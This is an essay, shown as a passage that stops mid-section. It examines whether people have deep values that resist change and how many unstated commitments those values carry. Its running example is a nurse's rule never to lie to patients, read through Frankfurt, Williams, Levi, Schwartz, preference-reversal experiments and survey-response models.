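# Whether People Have Deep Values That Resist Change, and How Much Those Values Leave Unstated

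## What it means to hold a value and to resist a change in it

Values, such as honesty and loyalty, are the lasting concerns people use to rank their options, or rule some out, across many different situations. Psychologists have been building questionnaires to measure values since the 1930s, and philosophers have argued for much longer about what it takes to hold one. People often discover what they think about a case only when they face it, and any value that fits into a sentence covers far more cases than its holder has ever thought about, although we ordinarily talk as if people already have their values and consult them when they face a choice. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of a person's values exists before a situation calls for it, and about how hard those values are to change.

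A nurse might sincerely say that she would never lie to a patient, and have worked by that rule for years, without having considered most of the cases it covers. A man who has been on the ward for months asks her why everyone is whispering, when the staff are planning a surprise party for him. A confused woman asks when her husband, who died six years ago, is coming to fetch her. A patient in a placebo trial asks whether his capsules, which may contain no drug, will help. Does the nurse's rule forbid a comforting falsehood in each of these cases, and if so, did it already forbid it before anyone had asked?

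### Values, preferences and what is in the nurse's head

Her honesty towards patients is a value because it applies to every patient on every shift. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, discusses two psychologists who use the word in this sense. Milton Rokeach defined values as enduring beliefs that some way of acting, or some end state, is preferable to its opposite. He listed 36 values, half of them end states such as self-respect and half ways of behaving such as politeness, and he thought that people share these values but rank them differently. Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is now the most widely used in psychology, also took values to be beliefs about what is desirable, and he tied them to emotion. He added that people are seldom aware of how their values affect everyday decisions, though they can become aware of them by reflecting.

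Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, describes values as general principles rather than checklists of what to do and when. Two societies can both prize achievement and disagree about what to achieve. Similarly, two nurses can both prize honesty, yet one will tell a widow that her husband is dead while the other asks her what he was like.

A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options in a particular choice, as when the nurse would rather give a patient his scan results herself tonight than leave them to the doctor in the morning. An attitude is a judgement about one object, such as her dislike of the new consent form. A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, the nurse tends to stop mid-sentence when she hears herself shading a prognosis. Personality traits are enduring dispositions, and Steinert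 distinguishes them from values on the grounds that people cite values to justify their actions. "Because I'm blunt" may explain why the nurse told a patient the truth, but it isn't a reason to think she was right.

All of that leaves open what the nurse has in her memory. She may carry an explicit representation of her value, that is, a stored item whose content is the value itself, roughly "do not lie to patients". An encyclopedia article by Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), *Belief*, sorts beliefs in a way that carries over to values. A belief is occurrent while it is at the front of someone's mind, and standing while it is not. The nurse's rule is occurrent when the man with the capsule puts his question, and standing while she sleeps. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also describe tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would accept at once, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald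 was not president of the United States. The counterpart for values is a tacit commitment, one that a person holds without any stored item that states it. The nurse has presumably never told herself not to invent a blood type for a patient who asks for his, yet she would agree as soon as someone raised it. (Social psychologists often use "implicit" for something else, an attitude that conflicts with the one a person consciously endorses, so "tacit" is the safer word.)

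The blood type is an easy case because the nurse can reach it from her existing rule in one step of reasoning. To apply the rule to the widow, she first has to decide whether playing along with a confused person counts as lying, and what she owes to someone who will forget the answer within ten minutes. It is much less clear that she already had a commitment about this case.

Some philosophers doubt that even holding the rule requires a stored item in the mind. Mandelbaum and Ballarini call them superficialists, and Eric Schwitzgebel is one. They think a belief is a pattern of dispositions, like a personality trait. No single state inside a person makes her extraverted, for example. If values work like that, the nurse's honesty could be real and consist only in how she tends to speak, feel and judge.

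### What moves her and what she answers for

A commitment is a value together with what it binds its holder to do, accept or refuse, whether or not she has thought of it. "Binds" has a psychological sense, which covers only what the nurse's value actually moves her to do, accept or refuse, and a normative sense, which covers whatever she is answerable for given what she has said, and that may be a good deal more.

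The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out the normative sense for belief. In an example from Levi (1999), *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, a man named Jones is certain that Bill is the father of Joe. Levi distinguishes three things in this belief. Jones has a commitment, which is an obligation to think and act in certain ways. He has some of the dispositions that would fulfil it, such as saying yes if asked and putting Joe on the list for a party for Bill's children. He also sometimes manifests a disposition, by actually saying yes. If Jones then learns that Joe is married to Sue, he is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he has not worked it out and could not answer if asked. Working it out later does not change his commitments, but it brings him closer to fulfilling them.

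Levi allows that people fall short through poor memory, limited ability to calculate or emotional disturbance, and he thinks everyone falls short somewhere. In his view, they are still obliged to do better. He says in passing that the same treatment suits changes in value judgement.

The nurse's case shows why this distinction matters for any study of whether values change. Suppose she has told the widow "he's on his way" every evening, until one night on the bus home it strikes her that this is a lie to a patient, and she stops. A researcher who records only her behaviour will report that her values have changed. On Levi's account, she has instead recognised and begun to act on a commitment she already had.

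In *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Olsson (2006) likens a commitment to believe to a promise, with some differences. He argues that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least somewhat more likely to keep it. The same applies to values. If committing to honesty made no difference to what nurses tell patients, a list of their commitments would be of no use to anyone who studies actual people.

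Robert Brandom, another philosopher, extends the normative sense to action. *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom 1998) treats forming an intention as acknowledging a commitment to act. Unlike a promise, this commitment is owed to nobody in particular, and its holder can change her mind essentially without penalty. While it is in force, though, it limits what else she may consistently intend or claim. Brandom elsewhere says that whoever makes a judgement takes on the task of fitting it together with her other judgements and rejecting whatever clashes with it.

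He also shows that the same conduct can rest on different patterns of reasoning. A man opens an umbrella because nothing else will keep him dry, which is a reason only if he wants to stay dry. A bank employee puts on a necktie because he is going to work, and his job gives him that reason whatever he wants. Someone keeps quiet about gossip because repeating it would do harm to no purpose, which is a reason for anyone. The nurse's sentence fits all three patterns, and she may never have asked herself which one she means. If honesty is her preference, her reason for it goes when the preference goes. If it is a rule of nursing, it also binds her colleagues and perhaps lapses when she retires. If it holds for everyone, the widow's daughter is also wrong to say that Dad is parking the car.

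Brandom also argues that when an extra fact would defeat a piece of reasoning, it does not follow that the absence of that fact was a hidden premise. A dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it, but not in a very strong electromagnetic field. Inside a Faraday cage in that field (a metal enclosure that blocks it), the match will light, unless there is no oxygen. Each added fact overturns the previous conclusion, and nobody can list all such facts in advance. Someone who adds "other things being equal" only acknowledges that such facts exist. Brandom holds that practical reasoning works the same way. So if the nurse misleads the man about his party and sees no conflict with her rule, that does not prove she had already stored an exception for parties.

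This fits poorly with Levi's model, in which a person is committed to everything that follows logically from her certainties. Adding new facts never removes a logical consequence, but it may remove a consequence of "never lie to a patient" if the rule admits exceptions of Brandom's kind. In that case, there is no fixed set of commitments for the nurse to come to recognize.

Brandom connects the normative sense with the psychological one through the words "should" and "shall". When the nurse says "I should tell her", she attributes a commitment to herself, much as she might attribute it to a colleague. When she says "I shall tell her", she acknowledges the commitment, and in a competent agent acknowledgement normally produces the act. In weakness of will, she attributes the commitment to herself, but this does not produce the act as acknowledging it normally would.

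Some philosophers doubt that commitments of this sort are normative. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission cannot be right, and that it is doubtful that commitment is normative. Sanders (2019), in *Commitments of Rationality*, describes the rival position, associated with W. V. Quine, that a belief is only a bundle of dispositions. Sanders defends norms, but more modest ones than Levi's. He holds that what a person ought to go on to believe depends partly on her abilities and concepts. By that standard, a nurse who has never heard of a placebo is answerable for less than one who runs trials.

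### Four ways to resist editing

Editing a value means changing what someone values by any route, including argument, payment, false feedback, injury and retraining. "Deep" values are supposed to resist this, but resistance can mean at least four things.

| Kind of resistance | What it would look like in the nurse |
|---|---|
| Persistence over years | At fifty she gives honesty the same place among her values as she did at thirty. |
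| Refusal to trade | No sum of money buys one false sentence to a patient. |
| Resistance to argument | A colleague makes a good case for comforting lies, and she does not move. |
| Detection or reversal of an alteration | Someone changes her recorded answer, or her view, without telling her, and she notices or drifts back. |

The fact that a value has lasted is poor evidence that it would resist change, because it may never have been challenged. Steinert cites the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson, who compared values to truisms because people so rarely question them. A nurse may have kept a rule for thirty years because nobody on her wards ever argued with it, and the first dementia specialist who does might persuade her to drop it in an afternoon. Her own impression of the rule's stability doesn't help much either, since people generally see their values as stable whether or not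 they are.

Steinert's examples of value change further distinguish resistance to an initial change from a tendency to return after one. In experiments that Arieli and colleagues published in 2014, people who completed a self-persuasion exercise gave more importance to the welfare of those they identify with, and the increase lasted up to a month. That suggests limited resistance to persuasion and no quick reversal, though a month is a short time over which to judge a change in values. After the attacks of September 11, Finnish students' priorities shifted easily towards security and tradition but soon went back.

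Refusing to trade a value, the mark of what psychologists call a sacred or protected value, is different from resisting arguments against it. The nurse could turn down every bribe and still listen when the specialist explains that the truth makes the widow grieve afresh each evening. Another nurse might accept a large enough bribe yet never change her mind in a discussion. Detecting a change is also different from resisting one. If a researcher secretly reverses the nurse's answer on a questionnaire and she then defends the reversed answer with conviction, she has failed to detect the change, but she might still rank honesty exactly as before when she answers the same questionnaire a year later.

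Behaviour alone often does not show whether a value has changed. Suppose a nurse who values honesty lies to a widow. Her value may have changed. She may also value honesty as much as before but have put another value first, since, as Oyserman points out, more than one of a person's values can apply to a situation and they can call for different choices. Or nothing at the time may have brought honesty to mind, and on Oyserman's reading of the evidence, even a sincerely endorsed value guides action only when it is salient at that moment. It would be fair to say that her honesty failed to resist change only in the first case.

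### Three questions that run together

The claim that people have deep values tends to combine three questions: whether values are stable, whether the mind stores them, and how many unstated commitments come with them.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the superficialists are right, the nurse could stay equally honest for forty years without her mind storing any statement of that value, so a survey that finds the same ranking decade after decade does not show whether values are stored. A stored value can also change. How the mind arranges what it stores matters too. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast a single web, in which a change to any belief can affect all the others, with separate fragments, which may hold several copies of the same belief. A nurse with a fragmented mind could give up the rule at work but, without noticing, still apply it to her mother.

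The number of unstated commitments depends heavily on the standard used to count them. Levi's standard includes everything that follows logically from what a person is committed to, so the number has no limit. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe tacit belief, on the representational picture, as what a person could easily derive from what she already has. Counting only that gives a smaller total, which includes the blood type but probably not the widow. Even a huge total is little evidence of stability, because if all those commitments depend on one sentence, the nurse loses them together when she gives it up.

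There are three views on these questions, and a person could accept parts of more than one. Defenders of a core hold that each person has a limited set of deep values that stay much the same and produce her judgements about particular cases. Defenders of construction hold that people form many value judgements only when a situation or a questioner demands them. Defenders of a milder version, activation, accept that the values exist beforehand but hold that they influence a judgement only when something brings them to mind. Defenders of the background hold that any value a person can state depends on many dispositions and assumptions that she has never represented to herself. One example is whatever lets the nurse see at once that a surprise party is not the sort of thing she meant.

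## The view that each person has a core of deep values

When the nurse says she could never lie to a patient, she may only mean that she would hate doing it. Defenders of a core think she may also be reporting that her honesty limits what she is able to will. On their view, she did not choose this limit, cannot remove it by choice, and would not want to. They add that people need such limits to decide anything, because a person can work out what is worth caring about only by starting from something she already cares about. If she could drop every concern at will, she would have nowhere to start.

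### Things a person cannot bring herself to do

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this view its best-known form. He called the limits on what a person can bring himself to do "volitional necessities", and one of his examples was Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other." In a passage quoted in *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* (Talmadge, 2004), Frankfurt points out that Luther knew he had the capacity to do what he said he could not do; he lacked the will to do it.

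Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, bases the idea on the difference between wanting something and caring about it. A man may want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire disappears. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it, and tries to renew the desire if it starts to fade. Love, as Frankfurt uses the word, is an involuntary kind of caring that aims at the good of one particular thing for its own sake. Its object may be a person, a tradition or a moral ideal. People cannot stop loving by deciding to, and they cannot help treating the good of what they love as a reason to act. If the nurse loves honesty in this sense, she will treat the fact that a statement would be a lie as a reason not to make it, whether or not she wants to.

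A volitional necessity differs from a strong desire in two ways. First, a strong desire may not be the person's own. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he adores. The desire is real and may be powerful, but the father recoils from it. Frankfurt holds that it gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. Second, desires compete with each other, while a volitional necessity removes an option from consideration. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Frankfurt replies that anyone who weighed that choice would already have something wrong with his will, even if he chose to save the world. By the same standard, a nurse who had to think about whether to accept £50 to tell a dying man he was cured would lack the value Frankfurt describes,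 even if she turned the money down.

Compulsion is harder to tell apart from volitional necessity, because an addict may be just as unable to do otherwise. Frankfurt answers that the addict gives in to a force he does not welcome, whereas the lover wholeheartedly accepts what constrains him and cannot help accepting it. There may be steps that would make his love fade, but he cannot bring himself to take them.

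The nurse could perhaps wear down her honesty by telling ten small lies a day until they stopped bothering her, but on Frankfurt's account her wholeheartedness leaves her no motive to begin. It doesn't protect her honesty from another person, an illness, or twenty years on an understaffed ward. Frankfurt also thinks an attitude is someone's own because she now identifies with it, however she came by it. So a value that somebody else had planted in the nurse could be as deep as one she grew up with.

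Talmadge, who treats addiction, applies the idea of volitional necessity to alcoholics who recover through Alcoholics Anonymous. He thinks they replace the compulsion to drink with a new constraint, "Today I will remain sober." If he is right, adults can acquire volitional necessities. But a person has to renew this resolution every morning, so it seems more like an effort than something he can't help.

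It is unclear how many people have a core as free of conflict as the one Frankfurt describes. To keep the discussion simple, he stipulates that lovers are never in conflict with themselves, but he admits that people usually are, and that often the most we can say is that part of someone loves a thing and part of her doesn't. He also says that we can't easily be sure what we can bring ourselves to do. So when the nurse says "I could never", she is making a prediction about herself that could be wrong.

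### Projects and moral incapacity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams came to a similar view by thinking about character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values, cares and life-projects. Williams thought that a person's character consists partly of her standing desires and concerns, which he called projects. Some of these, her ground projects, give her a reason to go on living. If honest nursing is a ground project for the nurse, a theory that requires her to drop it whenever a lie would produce slightly more happiness also requires her to give up part of what makes her interested in having a future.

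Frankfurt thinks Williams has this backwards. In his view, most people want to go on living and then look for worthwhile things to do, and only the seriously depressed need a project to keep them going. Williams therefore takes a person's deepest values to be whatever she in particular has built her life around, while Frankfurt takes them to be mostly what nearly everybody loves, such as being alive, being healthy, having some contact with others and being free from chronic pain and endless boredom. Frankfurt adds that each person has more particular loves as well.

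In *Moral incapacity*, Williams (2010) also discusses what we mean when we say of someone, usually in praise, that he "was not capable of acting in certain ways". Roman Altshuler reconstructs the argument in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Perry and Herrera, 2013). A person with a psychological incapacity would fail if he tried, as many of us would if we tried to eat the brain of a living monkey, whereas a person with a moral incapacity will not try. Someone deliberating can also take a psychological incapacity as a starting point, as when he knows that he never finishes a paper a month early and plans around that fact. A moral incapacity is instead a conclusion he reaches by deliberating, of the form "I can't do that."

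Altshuler gives the example of a butler with an honest disposition who finds that he must say yes when a constable asks whether his master is at home. His disposition alone does not settle the matter, because many honest people do not feel compelled to be honest about everything. In Williams's view, the butler discovers something about himself that he may not have known. He cannot undo it at will, since Williams holds that a person cannot lose an incapacity at will. The nurse might make the same kind of discovery the first time the widow asks for her husband.

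One objection uses the case of a revolutionary who decides, after careful thought, to shoot a comrade who betrayed the group, but then cannot pull the trigger. He concluded that he should shoot, so his incapacity can't be the conclusion of his deliberation. Williams replies that it is enough if the man could have reasoned his way to "I can't" from dispositions he already had. This reply handles the case but makes the test much harder to apply. Nobody can observe a deliberation that never took place, and at the moment of firing, a moral incapacity and an attack of nerves may look identical, even to the man himself.

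Philosophers also disagree about where these incapacities come from. Frankfurt locates them in the will, while *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* (2023) locates them in reason, arguing that this best explains how people know about their own incapacities. If so, a good enough argument might remove one. Others doubt that people need such limits. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects Frankfurt's claim that a will without such limits would be too empty to be autonomous. Helm's *Freedom of the Heart* treats the freedom to change what one cares about as central to being a person.

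### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Almost everyone cares about all of these goals to some extent, so people differ mainly in how they rank them. Psychologists can measure these rankings in thousands of people more easily than they can find out what each person considers unthinkable.

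Schwartz's 1992 version arranges ten basic values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Conformity and tradition share one segment. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action can often serve both. Someone who works for a promotion, for example, may gain both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one tends to get in the way of the other, as when a person who wants power over others also wants to treat everyone as an equal. Schwartz summarises the circle with two oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and concern for one's own success against concern for others. His questionnaire counts the nurse's honesty as part of benevolence, not as a separate basic value.

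The theory also predicts that if an attitude or habit goes with one value, its correlation with the other values should fall steadily in both directions round the circle and be lowest on the far side. Such a structure would make values somewhat harder to change, because no value could change much without others changing too. If the nurse came to care much more about power, the theory would predict that achievement would also become more important to the nurse, and universalism and benevolence less so.

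Schwartz's core is weaker than Frankfurt's. An order of importance shows which value a person usually puts first, but she might still put it second on a bad day or for enough money. Unlike Frankfurt's account, a ranking doesn't identify anything she would find unthinkable.

### Why a mind would hold on to its goals

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that keeping a goal after a better one has turned up is often beneficial when we consider a whole life instead of a single task. Models of decision-making often treat this persistence as a mistake. The paper is about chosen goals, such as cooking lasagne or winning a game, so applying its argument to honesty or loyalty is an inference. Still, each of its three reasons has a plausible counterpart for values.

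Their first reason is that stable goals save cognitive effort. Someone who settles on lasagne in the morning can ignore every other recipe for the rest of the day. A nurse who has settled on honesty similarly doesn't have to work out again, for each patient, whether to tell the truth. Switching from one mental representation to another also takes effort, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because people change their plans more readily than their goals. When the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets, they may drive across town for some before they will consider a different dish.

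A stable goal also shields people from competing temptations. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a small, earlier one while both are far off, then reverse their preference when the small one is close. If they don't reconsider their choice, they avoid deciding when the small reward is most tempting. In one study that Holton and colleagues describe, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for a rival temptation, such as "basketball". The nurse may be most tempted to say "he's on his way" at four in the morning, when the widow has asked for the fifth time and that answer would get everyone back to sleep.

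Goals can also sustain effort when there is no immediate reward. Health and friendship are good reasons to play football, but they don't help a player decide where to kick the ball, whereas wanting to score does. Holton and colleagues suggest that concrete goals supply their own reward signals and so let people act on values too abstract to guide them from minute to minute. They mention Saint Simeon Stylites, who lived on a pillar for 36 years for the sake of spiritual purity. The drawback is that people may keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving the value behind it.

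Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between two goals. When adults and children learned the costs only after choosing, they tended to stick with their choice. They had invested nothing in it yet, so reluctance to write off past investment can't fully explain their persistence. In another experiment, participants worked step by step towards a goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives varied. They paid less and less attention to information about the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The more committed they were, the less accurately they reported what they had seen of the alternatives.

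If values work in a similar way, the dementia specialist will not persuade the nurse by praising the beauty of a kind lie. She would do better to show her that honesty is failing by its own standards, perhaps because the widow hears the truth every evening and never remembers it.

These findings also pose a problem for the view that each person has a core of deep values, because the same mechanisms protect everyday goals such as making a lasagne. If selecting a goal is enough to make people stubborn about it, then their stubbornness is weak evidence that the goal rests on a deep value.

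### The case against fixed values

Critics of a fixed core start from the ways people's values change. People sometimes replace a value, as when a woman who has always eaten meat comes to believe that animals matter morally and stops. They may also add a new value to the old ones, such as compassion to courage. And they refine values they already have, as the nurse might if she began by thinking that honesty means never saying anything false and later decided that it also forbids true statements meant to mislead.

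A defender could reply that the later value was already present in a latent form and has since developed. Critics ask whether the change could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may come to think that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If the early hatred could lead to either view, it was not a hidden version of one of them. The defender can insist that the outcome was fixed but nobody could see it, but then the latent value is unobservable and predicts nothing.

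The critics' most general argument is that a mind with limited resources does not start out with a representation of everything it will meet, so people sometimes face situations they have no evaluation of. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not had to answer. The critics argue that people can form a view on something so new only by changing their values, unless they already had latent views on everything they would ever encounter, which is hard to believe of a finite mind.

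This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the widow's family ask the nurse to play a recording of the dead husband's voice each evening. The nurse has never imagined such a request, but if she refuses because it would deceive a patient, she has applied an old value to a new case without changing it. On Levi's account of commitment, a value can cover cases its holder has never considered. The argument works better where either answer would be faithful to her value. If Brandom is right that such rules have exceptions nobody could list in advance, cases like that may be common.

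The philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard describe larger changes. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change what people value in ways they cannot fully foresee. Most people go through at least one and do not generally try to avoid it. This is some evidence against the idea that people guard their deepest concerns, although a new parent may keep all her old values and rank them differently. Callard writes about aspiration, in which someone works towards a value that she only partly grasps. For example, a man might listen to difficult music because he suspects it has value and wants to love it, though he cannot yet say what is lovable about it. Callard regards this as a rational way of acquiring values. If she is right, a change in what somebody cares about can be something she achieves, rather than a failure of her core values to resist change.

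### Whether something deeper always stays the same

The obvious reply is that only shallow values change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates stops wanting it when he learns it is empty, but he likes chocolate as much as before. Perhaps the music lover has also always valued pleasure and merely found a new source of it.

This reply can be made whatever the man does. If he stops liking chocolate, we can say that he really valued tasty food, and if he loses interest in food, that he really valued pleasure. Since we can always posit a deeper value afterwards that stayed constant, we learn nothing about him from its constancy. Deeper values are also less useful for prediction. Knowing that someone values pleasure does not help us guess whether he will take to jazz or to fishing.

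A defender can meet this objection by specifying in advance which values stay constant. Rigoli (2021) does roughly this in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposing that the brain arranges values in three layers. Basic values are experiences with a built-in emotional quality, such as food, pain, social esteem or the sight of someone else suffering, and he takes them to be largely innate, stable and common to the species. Contextual values are things that lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general rules that people follow in every setting, and the brain selects the one that seems most likely to bring basic rewards overall.

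He illustrates the model with Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each ultimate value implies an action in each setting, and each action has some probability of reward.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Palace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Public square | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Formally, the brain picks the ultimate value *UV* with the highest *P*(*UV* | reward), the probability of that value given that reward occurs. This depends on the figures above, on how attractive each value seemed beforehand and on how often Alexander expects to be in each setting. If all three values seemed equally attractive and he expects to be in each setting equally often, the brain picks conquest, which averages 0.73, against 0.37 for each of the others. If he instead expects to spend more than about 76 per cent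 of his time in the palace, and the rest equally in the other two settings, it picks luxury. Once he has chosen conquest, he pursues it as an end in itself, even in the palace, where drinking would reward him more.

In this model, the "utmost purpose" of Alexander's life belongs to the upper layers and depends on where he expected to live. The constants are at the bottom, in experiences he shares with every foot soldier. The model therefore supports a kind of stable core, but not one that distinguishes him from other people. The nurse's honesty would also belong to the upper layers. Even the constants are compatible with very different lives, since social esteem could explain conquest or conspicuous poverty equally well.

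### An unchangeable core or a costly one

These arguments refute the claim that each person has an unchangeable core of her own, a claim Frankfurt himself does not make. He says that the more personal volitional necessities depend on variable conditions, and that even within one life "love comes and it goes." He treats only the universal ones as permanent. He writes that no rational person ever aims at death, disability or misery purely for its own sake. But he also says that anyone who did would be volitionally irrational, so his definition of "rational" largely protects the claim from counterexamples. The universal necessities also reveal the least about how one person differs from another.

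The more modest version holds that some of a person's values rarely change, and that changing them involves a loss. Critics of fixed values can accept this, since a value that rarely changes can still change. It also fits what Frankfurt and Williams say about the will. A person can be unable to drop a value today by deciding to, yet still lose it over ten years. Holton and colleagues describe how such a mechanism might work for goals. The mind checks the current goal against a threshold, such as an expected rate of progress, and reconsiders only when the goal falls short. When a value changes, the person also loses what depends on it. If the nurse stopped caring about honesty, she would lose many of her reasons for acting, the settled answers that save her from deliberating at four in the morning, and perhaps her interest in being a nurse.

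Unlike the claim that the core cannot change, this version could be shown to be false. Evidence would count against it if panel surveys found that people reorder their main values as casually as their tastes, if people gave up values they call sacred when offered enough money, or if brain disease could remove one value and leave the person's other concerns unchanged.

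## The view that values are constructed or activated when a situation calls for them

Suppose a survey interviewer calls the nurse on her day off and asks whether staff should always tell confused patients the truth. She thinks for a moment and says yes. On the construction view, she may have had no answer until she was asked. On the activation view, she already valued honesty, and the question only brought it to mind. The two views are easy to confuse because, under both, what people say and do will vary with the situation.

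On the construction view, people's values don't exist until a situation calls for them. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrate this in *Preference Reversals* (1990) with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last, who represents construction, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the activation view, people already have the values but often don't attend to them until a situation brings them to mind.

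### Two bets and two answers

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets. Each pair had a P bet, which gave a high probability of winning a modest amount, and a $ bet, which gave a lower probability of winning more. Participants chose the bet they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately.

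In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 participants (73 per cent) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite inconsistency was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen between the same two bets three times and priced each three times.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 (31%), for 1,600 points | 35 in 36 (97%), for 400 points |
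| Chance of losing | 25 in 36 (69%), for 150 points | 1 in 36 (3%), for 100 points |
| Average result per play | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His prices | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

He said "Yeah" when asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Yet if he stood by all of them, a trader could sell him A for 550 points, let him swap it for B, which he prefers, and buy B back for 400. He would then have neither A nor B and be 150 points poorer. His calm isn't unusual, since most people who see their own inconsistency in these tasks stand by both answers.

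Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people arrive at a price or a choice. Someone who sets a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, so the 1,600 points pull up the price of A. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. If that is right, neither the student's price nor his choice reflects a ranking he already had. Careless slips can't explain his answers, because he gave the same pattern three times. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports a follow-up in Las Vegas that found the reversals again, including with bets that lose money on average.

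Activation can't easily account for this result, because the student had both bets in front of him with every number printed and didn't need to be reminded of anything. But the preference he constructed was between two bets of almost identical average worth. His wish for more points rather than fewer presumably did not reverse. The experiment shows that people can construct a ranking of particular options, but it would take a further argument to show that they construct values like honesty or loyalty.

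Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, argues more broadly in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that the brain improvises beliefs, desires and explanations one at a time, as the moment requires, and that the sense of a hidden store behind them is an illusion. He begins with the example of Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about whether she really wanted to die, but she exists only in Tolstoy's text, so if the text doesn't settle the question, there is no answer. Chater thinks real people's motives are no deeper. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people defend choices they never made. He could also appeal to the argument that a finite mind cannot hold an evaluation of every situation it will meet.

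In Chater's view, people do not behave at random, because each improvisation leaves traces that later ones build on, much as a judge builds on precedent. A nurse who has answered honestly for twenty years will probably do so again tomorrow. Even in this radical version of construction, then, something persists from one question to the next, but it is a record of past improvisations rather than a general rule.

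### Survey answers that change

The political scientist Philip Converse came to a similar conclusion from survey data. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) draws on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their loyalty to a political party was far steadier, so carelessness alone does not explain the changes in their answers.

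One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random because they had no opinion to report.

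Christopher Achen (1975) argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that a person may hold a steady position and still answer a vague question differently on different days, because she has to guess what it means. When Achen corrected statistically for this error, the underlying attitudes looked much more stable. The dispute is over whether the changing answers come from people's attitudes or from the questions, and the raw answers would look the same either way.

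John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people hold a number of considerations about an issue, often conflicting reasons for leaning one way or the other, rather than a fixed opinion or none at all. In their model, a question brings a few of these considerations to mind, and people answer by averaging them. Zaller and Feldman also had interviewers ask people what they were thinking of as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and those whose considerations conflicted more gave less consistent answers from one interview to the next.

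### Ten considerations, three at a time

In a small version of this sampling model, the nurse has ten considerations about whether to tell the widow that her husband is dead. Seven favour telling her. For example, the widow has a right to know about her own life, and the daughter may let it slip anyway. Three count against it, such as the fresh grief every evening. Whenever someone asks, three of the ten come to mind at random and the nurse goes with the majority.

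There are 120 ways to draw three considerations from ten. In 35 of them all three favour telling her, and in another 63 exactly two do, so she answers "tell her" with probability 98/120, or about 82 per cent. If two interviewers ask her on separate days, the probability that she gives them different answers is 2 × (98/120) × (22/120), or about 30 per cent.

| Considerations for and against | Chance of answering "for" | Chance that two interviews disagree |
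|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 12% |
| 7 and 3 | 82% | 30% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 44% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |

The nurse constructs her answer every time and has no stored answer of "tell her" in memory. Her baseline is still stable. In a hundred interviews she would say "tell her" about 82 times, and she would say it about as often in the next hundred. A colleague with nine considerations for telling and one against would say it every time, because two of the three considerations she draws on would have to be against, and she has only one. She constructs her answer in the same way as the nurse, although her consistency would look to a researcher like the retrieval of a stored answer.

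Converse's figures can also be read in more than one way. If three people in ten always gave the same answer and the other seven chose between two answers at random, 13 in 20 would give the same answer in two interviews. If instead everyone leaned toward one side or the other and took that side eight times in ten, about 14 in 20 would. Two interviews can therefore barely distinguish a public that mostly has no opinions from one in which everybody leans. Ten interviews could, because people answering at random would split their answers about evenly, while people who lean would take the same side about eight times.

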